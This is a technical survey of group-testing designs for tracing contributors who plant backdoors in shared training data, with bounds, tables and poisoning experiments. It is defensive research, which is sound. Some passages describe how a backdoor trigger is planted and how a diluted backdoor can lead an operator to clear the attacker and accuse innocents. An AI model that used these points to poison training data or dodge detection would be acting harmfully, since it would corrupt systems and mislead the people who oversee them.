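| Attackers k | Fewest models with which pooling can save any | Contributors in the affine plane | Smallest group in which pooling saves a model |
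|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 12 | 10 |
| 3 | 16 | 20 | 17 |
| 4 | 25 | 30 | 26 |

For five attackers, k + 1 is 6, which is not a prime power. The theorem shows that at least 36 models are needed, and the polynomial construction with q = 7 uses 42 models for 49 contributors, so the exact threshold is between 36 and 42.

The theorem matters most to groups of 10 to 50 contributors, such as a network of hospitals. The table below shows how many models are enough in each case. The figures for one attacker follow from Sperner's theorem, and those for two are the fewest known, from Parida and Moura. The others come from affine planes and the polynomial construction, sometimes with an extra contributor or model added. Better designs may exist for three attackers among 30 contributors and for three or four among 50.

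| Contributors | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | Pooling saves no models from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 10 | k = 3 |
| 20 | 6 | 12 | 16 | 20 | k = 4 |
| 30 | 7 | 15 | 21 | 25 | k = 5 |
| 50 | 8 | 17 | 28 | 35 | k = 7 |

Pooling therefore saves many models when the operator fears one or two attackers, but very few when a tenth or more of a small group may be malicious. With 50 contributors and a limit of six attackers, the best possible design has 49 models, one fewer than training a model for each contributor. An operator might still pool in that case so that each model learns from seven or eight contributors' data instead of one's. Using a separable matrix changes little, because it is (k − 1)-disjunct and so needs at least k² models before it can use fewer models than there are contributors.

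### Attackers placed at random

If attackers are placed at random and the operator accepts a small chance of error, order k log n models are enough.

With a random matrix, a worst-case guarantee takes about k times as many models as a guarantee for one random set of attackers, because it has to protect every innocent contributor against every possible set of k attackers. The logarithm of the number of such combinations is about (k + 1) ln n. For one random set of attackers, only the n or so innocent contributors matter, and the logarithm falls to about ln n. If each model includes each contributor with probability 1/k, COMP then needs about e·k ln n models, or 1.88 k log₂ n.

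COMP does better if every contributor is in the same number of models, L, chosen at random. Set L = m ln 2 / k, so that k attackers corrupt about half the models. An innocent contributor escapes being cleared only if all L of its models are corrupted, which has a probability of about 1/2^L. For this to be unlikely for all n contributors, L must be a little more than log₂ n, which gives

m ≈ (1/ln 2)·k log₂ n ≈ 1.44 k log₂ n.

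Aldridge and colleagues report that more elaborate random designs and decoders reach the counting bound itself in the limit of large n, as long as k grows no faster than about n^0.41.

Even if attackers are not placed at random, the operator can supply the randomness by assigning contributors to columns by lot. Aldridge and colleagues note that randomly shuffling the columns of any fixed matrix gives every set of k attackers the same error probability as random placement would. This works only if the attackers are already fixed when the lots are drawn.

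The polynomial design of Kautz and Singleton also does well on average, without any randomness in the matrix. Inan, Kairouz and colleagues (2018), in *On the Optimality of the Kautz-Singleton Construction in Probabilistic Group Testing*, proved that it needs only order k log n models, with a constant of 4 in their analysis. In November 2026 Tran and Scarlett reduced the constant to 1/ln 2 for both COMP and DD. For COMP, this matches the constant for the random design that puts every contributor in the same number of models. For DD, random designs can still need fewer models, for example half as many when k is about √n.

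The new result requires the number of contributors n to be a power qʲ of the field size q, with j at least 2. It also requires q to grow in proportion to k, and k to be at least of order (log n)². For n = 1,000, (log₂ n)² is about 99, so a limit of k = 5 attackers is far below the range the theorem covers.

Here are the figures for n = 1,000 and k = 5. The rows marked "guide" come from asymptotic formulas, so they are not guaranteed to hold at this size.

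| Requirement | Models | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Counting bound, any method | at least 43 | exact |
| Any five attackers, lower bound with constant 1/2 | about 54 | guide |
| Any five attackers, polynomial construction (q = 11, degree at most 2) | 121 | exact |
| Any five attackers, random matrix | 529 | exact |
| Random attackers, COMP, equal number of models per contributor | about 72 | guide |
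| Random attackers, COMP, independent random assignment | about 94 | guide |
| Separate models | 1,000 | exact |

The figure of 72 models is optimistic. With that many, each contributor is in about ten, and an innocent one has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of having all ten corrupted, so the operator should expect to wrongly accuse about one of the 995 innocent contributors. Reducing the chance of any false accusation to around 1% requires putting each contributor in about 17 models and training about 120 in total. The polynomial design gives a complete guarantee against any five attackers with 121.

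Random placement matters more when there are many attackers. With up to 31 attackers among 1,000 contributors, (k + 1)² is 1,024, so a worst-case guarantee needs as many models as contributors. The average-case guide for COMP is about 450 models, or about 740 for a 1% chance of a false accusation.

### When the number of attackers is unknown

All these designs need a value of k, the number of attackers, before training begins. Bshouty (2026), in *A Tight Scale-Locality Bound for Partial Detection in Non-Adaptive Group Testing*, shows how not knowing k affects the number of tests needed. The theorem is about naming any ℓ of the attackers with constant probability, which is a smaller task than finding all of them. If the operator knows k to within a constant factor, order ℓ log(n/k) tests are enough. Without that knowledge, the task takes order ℓ log²(n/ℓ) tests, and no non-adaptive method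 can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

This is because a pool is informative only if its size suits the number of attackers. A model trained on a random 100 of 1,000 contributors misbehaves with a probability of 10% if there is one attacker, about 41% if there are five, and over 99% if there are fifty. A test whose outcome is almost certain in advance provides almost no information. An operator who can't rule out any of these cases therefore needs pools of every size, most of which turn out to be uninformative. Bshouty's matching method covers this range by running a separate design for each guess at the number of attackers (ℓ, 2ℓ, 4ℓ and so on). It also runs a few tests to estimate the true number, which indicates which design to read.

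Designing a disjunct matrix requires only an upper limit on the number of attackers, but setting that limit high to be safe requires training many more models. For 1,000 contributors, raising the limit from five attackers to ten increases the smallest polynomial design from 121 models to 352, even if there are no attackers.

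## Proofs for backdoored classifiers, where the true label is unknown

The designs so far assume that the operator can tell which models misbehaved. Blood testing meets this assumption because a positive result always means that somebody in the pool is infected. But a classifier only returns a label. If some of the nine models label an X-ray "healthy" and the rest label it "pneumonia", the operator doesn't know which group the attackers corrupted. A radiologist could determine the correct label for one image, but not for every image the system handles.

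Qiao and colleagues worked out which assignment matrices can still identify the attackers when the true label is unknown. Some of these designs also recover the correct label, so the hospitals could keep using the system before anyone has found the attackers.

### Two explanations for the same answers

In the nine-model design, hospital A supplies models 1 to 3, B supplies models 4 to 6, and C supplies models 7 to 9. Suppose that A and B are attackers, that their grey square makes a model answer "healthy", and that a marked image shows pneumonia. Now suppose instead that C is the only attacker, that its grey square makes a model answer "pneumonia", and that the marked image shows healthy lungs. The nine models give the same answers in both cases:

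| Case | Models 1–6 | Models 7–9 | A tenth model, trained on all 12 hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B attack, patient has pneumonia | healthy | pneumonia | healthy |
| C attacks, patient is healthy | healthy | pneumonia | pneumonia |

From the nine models alone, the operator can't tell who is guilty or whether the patient is ill. The same problem arises in each of the four directions of the square. It affects every case with one attacker and 12 of the 66 possible pairs of attackers.

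The other 54 pairs cross, and the operator can identify them without knowing the true label. If A and E are the attackers, models 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 give one answer and models 4, 6, 7 and 9 give the other. No hospital has all three of its models among 4, 6, 7 and 9, so no attacker could have corrupted exactly those four. The other five must be the corrupted ones, even though a majority vote would have chosen their answer.

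The tenth model resolves the remaining cases. Any attacker corrupts it, so it always gives the attackers' label on an image with the trigger. If all ten models agree, the operator accepts their answer. If they disagree, the tenth model is wrong, and so is every model that agrees with it. The operator then knows which models were wrong, and COMP can find the attackers as before.

### What the theory assumes about the attack

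Qiao and colleagues need two assumptions, independence and determinism. Independence, mentioned earlier, means that a backdoor that works in a model trained on everyone's data also works in any model whose training data includes the attacker's. Determinism means that every corrupted model gives the same wrong label to a given image with a given trigger.

Determinism matters when there are more than two labels. If a classifier distinguishes ten diseases and the clean models are accurate, they all give the true label. With determinism, the corrupted models all give the attackers' label, so only two labels appear, and the operator can write one as 1 and the other as 0. Without it, the corrupted models could give several different labels, and the operator would not know which ones to group together.

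The limit k applies only to attackers who share a trigger. If all twelve hospitals were malicious but each used its own trigger, a design with k = 1 would still work, because each trigger activates only one hospital's backdoor. If several groups of attackers use different triggers, k must be at least the size of the largest group.

### Detection, correction and tracking codes

Take every non-empty set of at most k contributors and form the OR of its columns. The three types of code place increasingly strict conditions on these ORs:

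- In a detection code, every contributor is in at least one model, every model uses at least r contributors, and no OR consists entirely of 1s.
- A correction code is a detection code in which no two ORs are complementary, meaning that one has a 1 exactly where the other has a 0. In other words, their XOR is never all 1s.
- A tracking code is a correction code that is also separable up to k.

If an OR is all 1s, the attackers have corrupted every model, so all the models agree on the wrong label and the image looks like an ordinary one. The OR of A and B is the complement of C's column, so the nine models alone are not a correction code.

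Separability alone is not enough. In Kautz and Singleton's four-model example, which is separable up to 2, P and Q together corrupt every model, so the operator would see four identical wrong answers and suspect nothing. A fifth model trained on every contributor's data would give the same wrong answer.

A k-disjunct matrix avoids this problem as long as there are more than k contributors. Every innocent contributor is in some clean model, so the attackers cannot corrupt all the models. Adding a model trained on everyone's data then turns the matrix into a correction code, because every OR has a 1 in the new row, so no two ORs are complementary. The disjunct matrix already distinguishes the sets of attackers, so the result is a tracking code. For 144 contributors and two attackers, the 27-model design from earlier becomes a tracking code with 28 models.

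The extra model is not always necessary. Two sets of contributors can have complementary ORs only if no model includes members of both, so a detection code is already a correction code if every two contributors share a model. Parallel hospitals share none of the first nine models, but they share the tenth.

### How many models detection needs

To detect any k attackers, the operator needs every set of k contributors to be left out of at least one model. Each model must therefore leave out at least k contributors. If each model must also use at least r contributors, the smallest possible number of contributors is n = k + r.

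In this smallest case, every model leaves out at most k contributors, so it can exclude only one set of k attackers. There are C(k + r, k) such sets, and one model for each is both necessary and sufficient. Qiao and colleagues prove that this number is the minimum and that only one matrix achieves it, apart from reordering the rows and columns.

They build the matrix recursively. Pick one contributor. Some models include that contributor and need r − 1 more from the rest. The others leave that contributor out and have k − 1 more to leave out. If H(k, r) is the matrix, then

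H(k, r) = [ 1  H(k, r − 1) ; 0  H(k − 1, r) ],

where the semicolon separates the upper block of rows from the lower one. The recursion stops at H(k, 1), which gives each of k + 1 contributors a separate model, and at H(1, r), in which each model leaves out one contributor. For k = 2 and r = 2 the result is:

| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
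| Model 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Model 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If W and X are the attackers, they corrupt the first five models, and only model 6 gives the right answer. The operator can still trust model 6, because no one or two contributors could corrupt it without also corrupting another model. When r is at least 2, any two contributors share a model, so these matrices are already correction codes. When r = 1, no two contributors share a model, so the operator needs one more model, trained on everyone's data, for a total of k + 2.

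For larger groups, Qiao and colleagues duplicate columns. Let W, X, Y and Z each stand for three hospitals that always appear together. The same six models now cover twelve hospitals, and each uses half of them. Two attackers in the same trio corrupt the same models as one attacker would, so the guarantee still holds. Six models would also be enough for 1,200 contributors, because the number of models depends only on k and the share r/n.

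In general, let p = ⌊(n − r)/k⌋ and r₀ = ⌈r/p⌉, and split the contributors into k + r₀ groups as equal in size as possible. This takes C(k + r₀, k) models, except when r₀ = 1, where it takes k + 2.

Mathematicians had already studied the detection problem in the form of covering designs. *New constructions for covering designs* (Gordon, Kuperberg and Patashnik, 1995) defines a covering design as a collection of equal-sized blocks of points in which every set of t points lies inside some block. Here each block is the set of contributors that one model leaves out, and t is k. The number of models that duplication needs for detection matches a bound that Rees and colleagues proved in 1999, which *Ordinal Maximin Guarantees for Group Fair Division* (2024) quotes as a lemma.

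For two attackers among twelve hospitals and models that use half the data, duplication gives the fewest possible models, though not in every case. Every hospital must be left out together with each of the eleven others. Each model that leaves out a given hospital leaves out at most five others, so at least three models must leave out that hospital. This makes at least 36 omissions across the twelve hospitals, and each model accounts for at most six, so at least six models are necessary.

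### Stacking two matrices to find the attackers

Contributors with identical columns are in the same models, so a correction code built this way can identify a guilty group but not a guilty member. To obtain tracking, Qiao and colleagues stack a correction code on a matrix that is separable up to k and has a row weight of at least r. The operator uses the correction code to find which label is the attackers', then reads each output from the separable matrix as "misbehaved" or "clean" and decodes the results in the usual way.

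The paper's example handles two attackers among eight contributors, with at least two contributors per model. It uses eleven models, four for correction and seven for separation, which is more than the number of contributors. If the row weight did not matter, one model per contributor and one trained on everyone would be enough.

Stacking is convenient but does not always give the smallest code. Removing three parallel hospitals and any one other from the nine-model design leaves eight hospitals, with at least two in every model. Together with the model trained on everyone, these nine models meet the same requirements, for a total of ten. The full design, with twelve hospitals, also needs only ten models.

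### Majority voting and the limit on row weight

An operator who only wants the correct label could let the models vote. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), a hash function assigns each training example to one of several disjoint groups using only the example's content, so adding a poisoned example cannot move any other example to a different group. The method trains one model on each group and outputs the models' most common prediction.

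Suppose that the winning label has v votes and the runner-up has u. Each corrupted model can take one vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which closes the gap by two. The result therefore cannot change as long as the number of corrupted models is at most

⌊(v − u − t)/2⌋,

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. The proof makes no assumption about the attack, apart from limiting how many groups it reaches. It also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger does not mislead clean models, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out.

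If each contributor's data goes into only one group, k attackers can corrupt at most k models, and the 1/(2k + 1) limit on each model's share of the data applies. The polynomial designs meet the same limit when the field size q is at least 2k + 1. In the design for 25 contributors, two attackers corrupt at most six of the 15 models, so a simple majority of the models is right, and no extra model is needed.

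Overlapping groups can do slightly better. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FLCert*, apply voting to federated learning, with either disjoint groups or random groups of fixed size. Among all possible groups of r contributors, the share that includes at least one of k attackers is

1 − C(n − k, r)/C(n, r).

If the clean models all agree, voting succeeds when the attackers corrupt fewer than half of the models. With two attackers among twelve hospitals, this allows groups of r = 3 hospitals. No choice of groups allows r = 4, because an average pair of attackers would then corrupt more than half of the models.

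The codes of Qiao and colleagues can go much further. This table compares designs for two attackers among twelve hospitals:

| Design | Models | Fewest hospitals in any model | Can identify individual attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five disjoint groups, majority vote | 5 | 2 | no |
| Every possible group of three, majority vote | 220 | 3 | yes |
| Three disjoint groups, plus one model on everyone | 4 | 4 | no |
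| Nine-model design, plus one model on everyone | 10 | 4 | yes |
| Four groups of three, combined two at a time | 6 | 6 | no |
| Six groups of two, combined four at a time | 15 | 8 | no |
| Every possible group of ten | 66 | 10 | yes |

The third design uses fewer models than five-way voting and trains each on more data. The operator could instead train each model on data from ten of the twelve hospitals, but would then need 66 models.

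The number of models needed grows quickly with the number of attackers. If each model uses data from half the contributors, the probability that a given model includes none of k randomly chosen attackers is at most 1/2^k, so detection takes at least 2^k models. For ten attackers, that minimum is 1,024 models, and column duplication uses 184,756. Qiao and colleagues conclude that no method of this type scales when a fixed share of the contributors are attackers and each model must use a large fixed share of the data.

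### Where voting stands now

Voting remains the standard way to get guarantees that do not depend on the type of attack. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, call it the state of the art against general poisoning. There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that other methods can do much better. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, conjecture that if a task takes at least s clean examples to learn, no defence with N training examples can tolerate more than about N/s poisoned ones. They prove this in several simple settings. If it holds in general, voting is optimal up to a constant factor.

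Improvements to the grouping itself have been modest. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), by the same three researchers, put each example in several overlapping groups while keeping the share of the data each model saw the same. This raised the proportion of test images with a guaranteed correct answer by at most 3 to 5 percentage points on three image datasets.

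Newer work applies voting to other systems or tightens the proofs. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) splits 50,000 examples of tool use among 500 small language models, which vote on which tool to call. In the median test case, an attacker would have to alter about 249 examples to make the ensemble call a different tool. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without this training, but it took 150 seconds per answer on a single graphics processor instead of 0.3.

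Splitting the data can also remove information the models need to learn. Gosch, Chen and colleagues studied networks of linked items, few of which have labels, in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026). On one dataset, dividing the labels into 80 groups reduced accuracy from about 79% to about 40%. They recovered much of the loss by letting the models generate additional labels and links.

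Mohgaonkar and colleagues question whether so many groups are necessary. The usual proof assumes that a single altered label can corrupt a model. They used a theoretical type of very wide network to calculate how many altered labels each model could withstand. With this calculation, ten groups tolerated 26.5% more altered labels in the median case on a standard image dataset than 1,000 groups did under the usual proof. This helps less against a malicious hospital, which could alter thousands of labels at once.

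Most of these guarantees are for a limited number of poisoned examples, not malicious contributors. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the classification of at least half of the test images against nine inserted or deleted training images, but a single contributor could easily exceed that number. Cao and colleagues gave guarantees for a limited number of malicious contributors. With 1,000 contributors in 500 disjoint groups, they could guarantee the right answer for 81% of handwritten digits even if any 100 contributors were malicious. A model can learn to classify digits from about two contributors' data, which may not be true of X-rays.

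### What can go wrong without independence

Cao and colleagues also prove that their guarantee is the best possible if nothing is known about how the models learn. For any larger number of attackers, some training algorithm makes the vote fail or end in a tie. The codes of Qiao and colleagues can exceed the limits of voting only because the assumptions of independence and determinism rule out such cases.

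Even with both assumptions, clean models make ordinary mistakes. If five of six models give one answer and the sixth gives another, there may be two attackers, or the sixth model may be wrong. Qiao and colleagues therefore expect a code built for two attackers to handle only one reliably in practice, and use a probabilistic decoder that allows for such mistakes.

A failure of independence can do more damage. Suppose C is the only attacker and wants its trigger to produce "healthy". If all hospitals supply equal amounts of data, C provides a quarter of the data for models 7, 8 and 9 but only a twelfth for the tenth model. The backdoor might work in those three models but be too diluted to affect the tenth. On a marked pneumonia image, models 7 to 9 would output "healthy", and all the others, including the tenth, would correctly output "pneumonia". The operator's rule treats the tenth model's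 output as the attackers' label, so the operator would return "healthy", accuse A and B, and clear C. The outputs are fully consistent with two attackers, so the operator would get no warning.

The operator could reduce this risk by replacing the tenth model with two smaller ones, one trained on hospitals A to F and the other on G to L. Parallel hospitals would still share a model, so the eleven models would form a tracking code, and no model would use more than half of the hospitals. If C's backdoor failed to take hold in the larger model trained on C's data, no set of one or two attackers could explain the outputs, so the operator would at least know that an assumption had failed.

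## Proofs and simulations for unreliable test results

A test on a trained model can be wrong in two ways. In a false alarm, a clean model looks attacked, perhaps because it makes an ordinary mistake on a difficult X-ray. In a missed backdoor, an attacked model looks clean, because too little of its training data was poisoned or because the trigger doesn't work on the X-ray used in the test. The group testing literature calls these false positive and false negative tests, which are easy to confuse with wrongly accused and missed contributors.

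### One wrong result among nine models

Suppose again that A and E are the attackers in the nine-model design, so models 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 should misbehave and the rest should be clean. One wrong result has these effects:

| Wrong result | COMP accuses | DD accuses |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, E | A, E |
| False alarm in model 6 | A, E, K | A, E, K |
| Missed backdoor in model 3 | E | E |
| Missed backdoor in model 2 | nobody | nobody |

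Model 6 was the only clean model that included K, so after its false alarm COMP can't clear K. DD also identifies K as malicious, because other clean models rule out B, F and H, leaving K as the only suspect in model 6. The operator should worry about having three suspects, A, E and K, because the design is for two attackers. But any two of them would explain the outputs equally well, with one wrong result for each pair.

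If the test misses model 3's backdoor, COMP clears A. Model 1 misbehaves although COMP has cleared all four of its hospitals, so the operator knows that some result is wrong. If only one result is wrong, E must be guilty, but E may have acted alone or with A, G or K. Model 2 was trained on data from both attackers, so if the test misses its backdoor, COMP clears them both.

COMP still never misses an attacker if false alarms are the only errors, because every clean output is then correct. DD can accuse innocents after either kind of error. If B, E and G are the attackers and the test misses the backdoor in model 1, COMP clears G and K. That leaves the innocent L as the only suspect in model 9, and DD accuses B, E and L.

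### Disjunct matrices with a margin

A disjunct matrix guarantees that every innocent contributor is in at least one clean model, and an error-tolerant disjunct matrix raises this minimum to z. Formally, for any k columns and any other column, at least z rows have a 1 in the other column and 0s in all k. Ngo and Rudra (2011), in *Error-correcting group testing matrices*, pair this matrix with a stricter version of COMP. If at most u backdoored models test clean, the decoder clears a contributor only after finding them in u + 1 models that test clean.

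An attacker can appear in at most u such models, so the decoder never clears one. An innocent contributor starts with at least z clean models and may lose f of them to false alarms. It needs u + 1 to remain, so the decoder is always right exactly when

z ≥ f + u + 1.

Often the operator knows only a limit, e, on the total number of errors, not how many are false alarms and how many are misses. The decoder must then require e + 1 clean models to clear a contributor, even if all e errors are false alarms, so z must be at least 2e + 1. Bui, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2018) give the equivalent error tolerance, ⌊(z − 1)/2⌋, in *Sublinear decoding schemes for non-adaptive group testing with inhibitors*.

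The simplest way to raise z is to train every model z times. Three copies of the nine-model design make 27 models, and the decoder clears a hospital after two clean results. If one copy of model 6 gives a false alarm, K still has two clean results and is cleared. If one copy of model 3 misses the backdoor, A has only one clean result and is not cleared. The design therefore tolerates any single error. But if the poison was too diluted to affect one copy of model 3, it would probably fail in the other two as well, which counts as three errors in the proof.

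Different combinations of contributors are cheaper than copies. In the polynomial designs, a contributor in w models shares at most d of them with any other contributor, so z is at least w − kd. Take the earlier design with field size 7 and polynomials of degree at most 2, which uses 49 models for 343 contributors. Each contributor is in seven models, and the operator can use the same models in several ways:

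| Attackers allowed for | z | Wrong results of any kind absorbed | Clean models required to clear someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The operator can choose the row after training, since only the decoder changes. For two attackers and perfect tests, 35 models would be enough, so tolerating one error requires 14 more. Training three copies of each of the 35 models would require 70 more.

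Ngo and Rudra show that order k² log(n/k) + zk models are enough, and that at least order k² log n / log k + zk are necessary. Raising z by one therefore adds a number of models proportional to k, however many contributors there are.

This works well for a fixed number of errors, but errors usually grow with the number of models. If 5% of results are wrong, 49 models produce two or three errors on average. The share of errors a large design can tolerate is also limited. With k attackers, a random model clears a given innocent contributor with a probability of at most k^k/(k + 1)^(k+1). Ngo and Rudra quote a 1989 theorem by D'yachkov, Rykov and Rashad that if z is at least this fraction of the number of models, the number of contributors cannot grow exponentially with the number of models. For two attackers the fraction is 4/27, and a large design can tolerate errors of unknown kind in at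 most about half that fraction, or 7%, of its models. For five attackers the limit is about 3%.

### Tests that fail at random

A worst-case proof lets the errors fall wherever they do the most harm. Ordinary training failures are less malicious, and researchers have modelled them as random in several ways:

- Every result flips with the same probability, or false alarms and missed positives each have their own probability. *Non-adaptive Group Testing* (2012) covers both versions.
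- Each defective item in a pool independently fails to have any effect with some probability. *Note on Noisy Group Testing* (2010) combines this with random false alarms, and points out that pools with more defective items are less likely to test negative.
- The error rate depends on how many items are in the pool, a dilution effect that Bui, Kojima and colleagues (2018) study in *Efficient Decoding Schemes for Noisy Non-Adaptive Group Testing*.

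The second model is a natural first description of a backdoor that sometimes fails. Cheraghchi, Hormati and colleagues (2010) developed it for epidemics in *Group Testing with Probabilistic Tests*, where a person sent to meet infected people may not catch the disease. Let p be the probability that an attacker in a trained model's data pool affects that model. With p = 0.8, a trained model with one attacker looks clean 20% of the time, and one with two attackers looks clean 4% of the time.

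Their decoder is again the error-tolerant version of COMP, which accuses a contributor if at most e of its models look clean. The threshold e is set slightly above the number of clean-looking models that an attacker would have by chance. They prove that a random matrix with order K log N / p³ tests finds one fixed set of K defective items among N with high probability. A matrix that works for every possible set of K defective items takes order K² log(N/K) / p³ tests.

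The factor 1/p³ arises because each contributor must be in many models and each model must be small. If an attacker is in w models, about (1 − p)w of them are clean, while nearly all of an innocent contributor's w models are clean if few of them contain attackers. This gap of about pw stands out from random variation only if w is of order log N / p². To keep attackers out of most of an innocent contributor's models, each model must include each contributor with a probability of order p/K. Dividing w by that probability gives the bound.

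They ran 4,000 simulated trials with 100,000 items, ten of them defective, and p = 0.8. Their formulas predicted a high probability of failure with 3,000 tests, but the decoder failed much less often. Even so, 3,000 is roughly ten times the number of tests that the asymptotic formula for COMP gives with perfect tests and an independent random matrix.

Other decoders use the evidence better. Aldridge and colleagues compared five in simulations with 500 items, ten of them defective, where each result flipped with a probability of 5%. Noisy COMP, which here accused an item if at least 86% of its tests were positive, needed the most tests. A noisy version of DD did better. It clears items that are in too many negative tests, then accuses those that are the only remaining suspect in enough positive ones. If false alarms are the only errors, the first threshold can be zero, as in ordinary DD, and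 if missed positives are the only errors, the second can be. The best results came from belief propagation, which repeatedly updates each item's probability of being defective, followed closely by linear programming, which looks for a small set of items that explains the results with few errors. These two are also the decoders with the weakest theory behind them. (A decoder of the probabilistic kind appears again in the federated experiments.)

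All these random models treat failures in different tests as independent. That is doubtful for a hospital that supplied too few poisoned images, because its backdoor might fail in nearly every model trained on its data, and training more models wouldn't help much.

### Workers who misbehave only some of the time

A separate literature on computing workers studies failures that occur together. These workers are machines that carry out calculations for a server and contribute no data. Jain, Cardone and Mohajer (2023), in *Probabilistic Group Testing in Distributed Computing with Attacked Workers*, consider a server that splits a series of matrix calculations among n workers, L of them compromised. In each time slot, a compromised worker returns a wrong result with probability α and otherwise behaves honestly, and it behaves the same way in every test of that slot.

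The server encodes the work so that correct results satisfy a set of equations, each involving a group of workers. A group fails if its equation does not hold. In each slot, a worker scores 1 if all its groups fail, 0 if any group passes, and a small fraction if it was in no group. The server flags workers whose total score reaches a threshold. The proof uses a threshold of twice the expected total for an honest worker.

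450(1 + β)·L ln n / α tests are enough to identify all the compromised workers with an error probability of at most n^(−β). For random matrices whose density does not depend on α, this is within a factor of order log(1/α) of the best possible. The bound grows as 1/α, more slowly than the 1/p³ above, because the errors within a slot are consistent. A worker that cheats in a slot does so in all its groups, so that slot works like a set of perfect tests, and the server only needs enough slots in which each compromised worker cheats.

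Jain and colleagues give no simulations, and the constant in their formula is large. With 1,000 workers, five compromised, α = 1/2 and β = 1, the formula allows about 62,000 tests. That many tests is practical when each one is a quick check of an equation, but not when each one requires training a model.

*Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (Martínez-Luaña, Gude-Santos and colleagues, July 2026) describes a working system that uses a similar idea. A master computer holds the training data and sends encoded pieces to workers, which run the model on them. The master can reconstruct the answer approximately from any large enough group of results. It forms pools that each contain 5–20% of the workers on average. The number of pools is proportional to s log N, where N is the number of workers and at most s of them return false results. A pool fails if its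 reconstruction differs from a reference by more than a threshold τ. A decoder for noisy group testing then identifies suspects, and the master discards their results and reconstructs the answer from the rest.

Reconstructions from even honest pools differ slightly because they are approximate. The theoretical limit on this difference is too loose to catch many false workers. The master therefore runs a small sample of the work itself, measures the largest difference D between honest reconstructions, and sets τ = aD, where a is at least 1. Martínez-Luaña and colleagues explain that the decoder's settings must balance removing honest workers, which makes the reconstruction less precise, against leaving false ones in.

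They report only the accuracy of the final model, not counts of either mistake. When some workers added noise to their results, the protected classifier of handwritten digits reached 97.8% accuracy after five rounds, compared with 63.3% for the unprotected version. With no attack, the protected version reached 97.2%. The pruning removed most of the damage, but accuracy is too insensitive to show how many honest workers were discarded.

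The matrices, the scoring and the choice of threshold carry over to data contributors. Workers are easier to test, though, because the master can check a worker's result against the others or recompute it, and can test new groups at any time. Wrongly excluding a hospital also means losing its patients' data, rather than the computing capacity lost with a worker. Intermittent behaviour has a counterpart in federated learning, where a contributor could send honest updates in some rounds. With separately trained models, an input with a particular trigger acts like a time slot, because it activates only the backdoors of attackers who planted that trigger. Adding up scores over several suspicious inputs could therefore expose attackers that a single input would miss, if the models learned their backdoors.

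### Moving the threshold

Every noisy decoder described here has at least one number that decides how much evidence is enough for an accusation. An invented example shows what changing it does. Suppose there are 1,000 contributors, five of them attackers, and about 155 models. Each contributor is in 20 models chosen at random, so about half of all models contain an attacker. Each result is wrong with a probability of 5%. An attacker then sees each of its models come out clean with a probability of 5%, and an innocent contributor with a probability of about 50%. If results are treated as independent, the binomial distribution gives the following averages:

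| Accuse if at most this many of the 20 models look clean | Attackers missed, out of 5 | Innocents accused, out of 995 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary COMP) | 3.2 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 5.9 |

Ordinary COMP misses most attackers here, although it never misses one when tests are perfect. Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 catches almost one more attacker on average and accuses about 0.2 more innocents. Raising it from 3 to 4 would accuse about 70 more innocents for each additional attacker caught. The trade-off worsens quickly because there are 199 times as many innocents as attackers.

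The operator can also fix the risk of false accusation in advance. One method that Aldridge and colleagues describe gives each contributor a score. For each model, it takes the base-2 logarithm of how many times likelier the output would be if that contributor were an attacker, then adds up the results. In a random design, an innocent contributor reaches a score of γ with a probability of at most 2^(−γ). For 995 innocents, a threshold of 16.6 keeps the chance of accusing any of them to about 1% at most. Raising the threshold by one point halves that bound, but more evidence is then needed to identify an attacker. *Near-Optimal Noisy Group Testing via Separate Decoding of Items* (2017) derives separate bounds on the number of tests for operators who accept a few false accusations, a few missed attackers, or a few of both.

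The two concessions don't save the same number of tests, even when tests are perfect. McMorrow and Scarlett (2025), in *Optimal Non-Adaptive Group Testing with One-Sided Error Guarantees*, compare tracing traitors, where avoiding false accusations matters most, with quarantining people early in an epidemic, where missing a carrier is worse. For large groups, an operator who must accuse no innocents but may miss a small share of the attackers needs only the number of tests in the counting bound. Catching every attacker while accusing a few innocents takes about 1.44 times as many, whatever the design, once k grows at least as fast as √n. However, the decoder that reaches the lower number takes exponential time, and DD, the practical choice, also needs about 1.44 times the counting bound. When k grows more slowly than about n^0.41, exact identification already meets the counting bound, so neither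 concession reduces the leading term.

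## Experiments with separate models trained on coded subsets

Qiao and colleagues also tested their codes on real classifiers, using two standard sets of small images with ten classes each. They trained a small four-layer network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They used ResNet18, a common 18-layer image network, for the photographs of CIFAR-10.

The experiments divided the training images among 16 contributors to test tracking and among 12 to test correction, with up to three attackers among them. Each attacker added a random 3 × 3 pixel trigger to 5% of its images and relabelled them as a randomly chosen class. If 16 contributors share MNIST's 60,000 training images equally, each attacker poisons about 188. One attacker's poisoned images then make up about 1.25% of the training data for a model with four contributors, and about 0.45% for a model with eleven.

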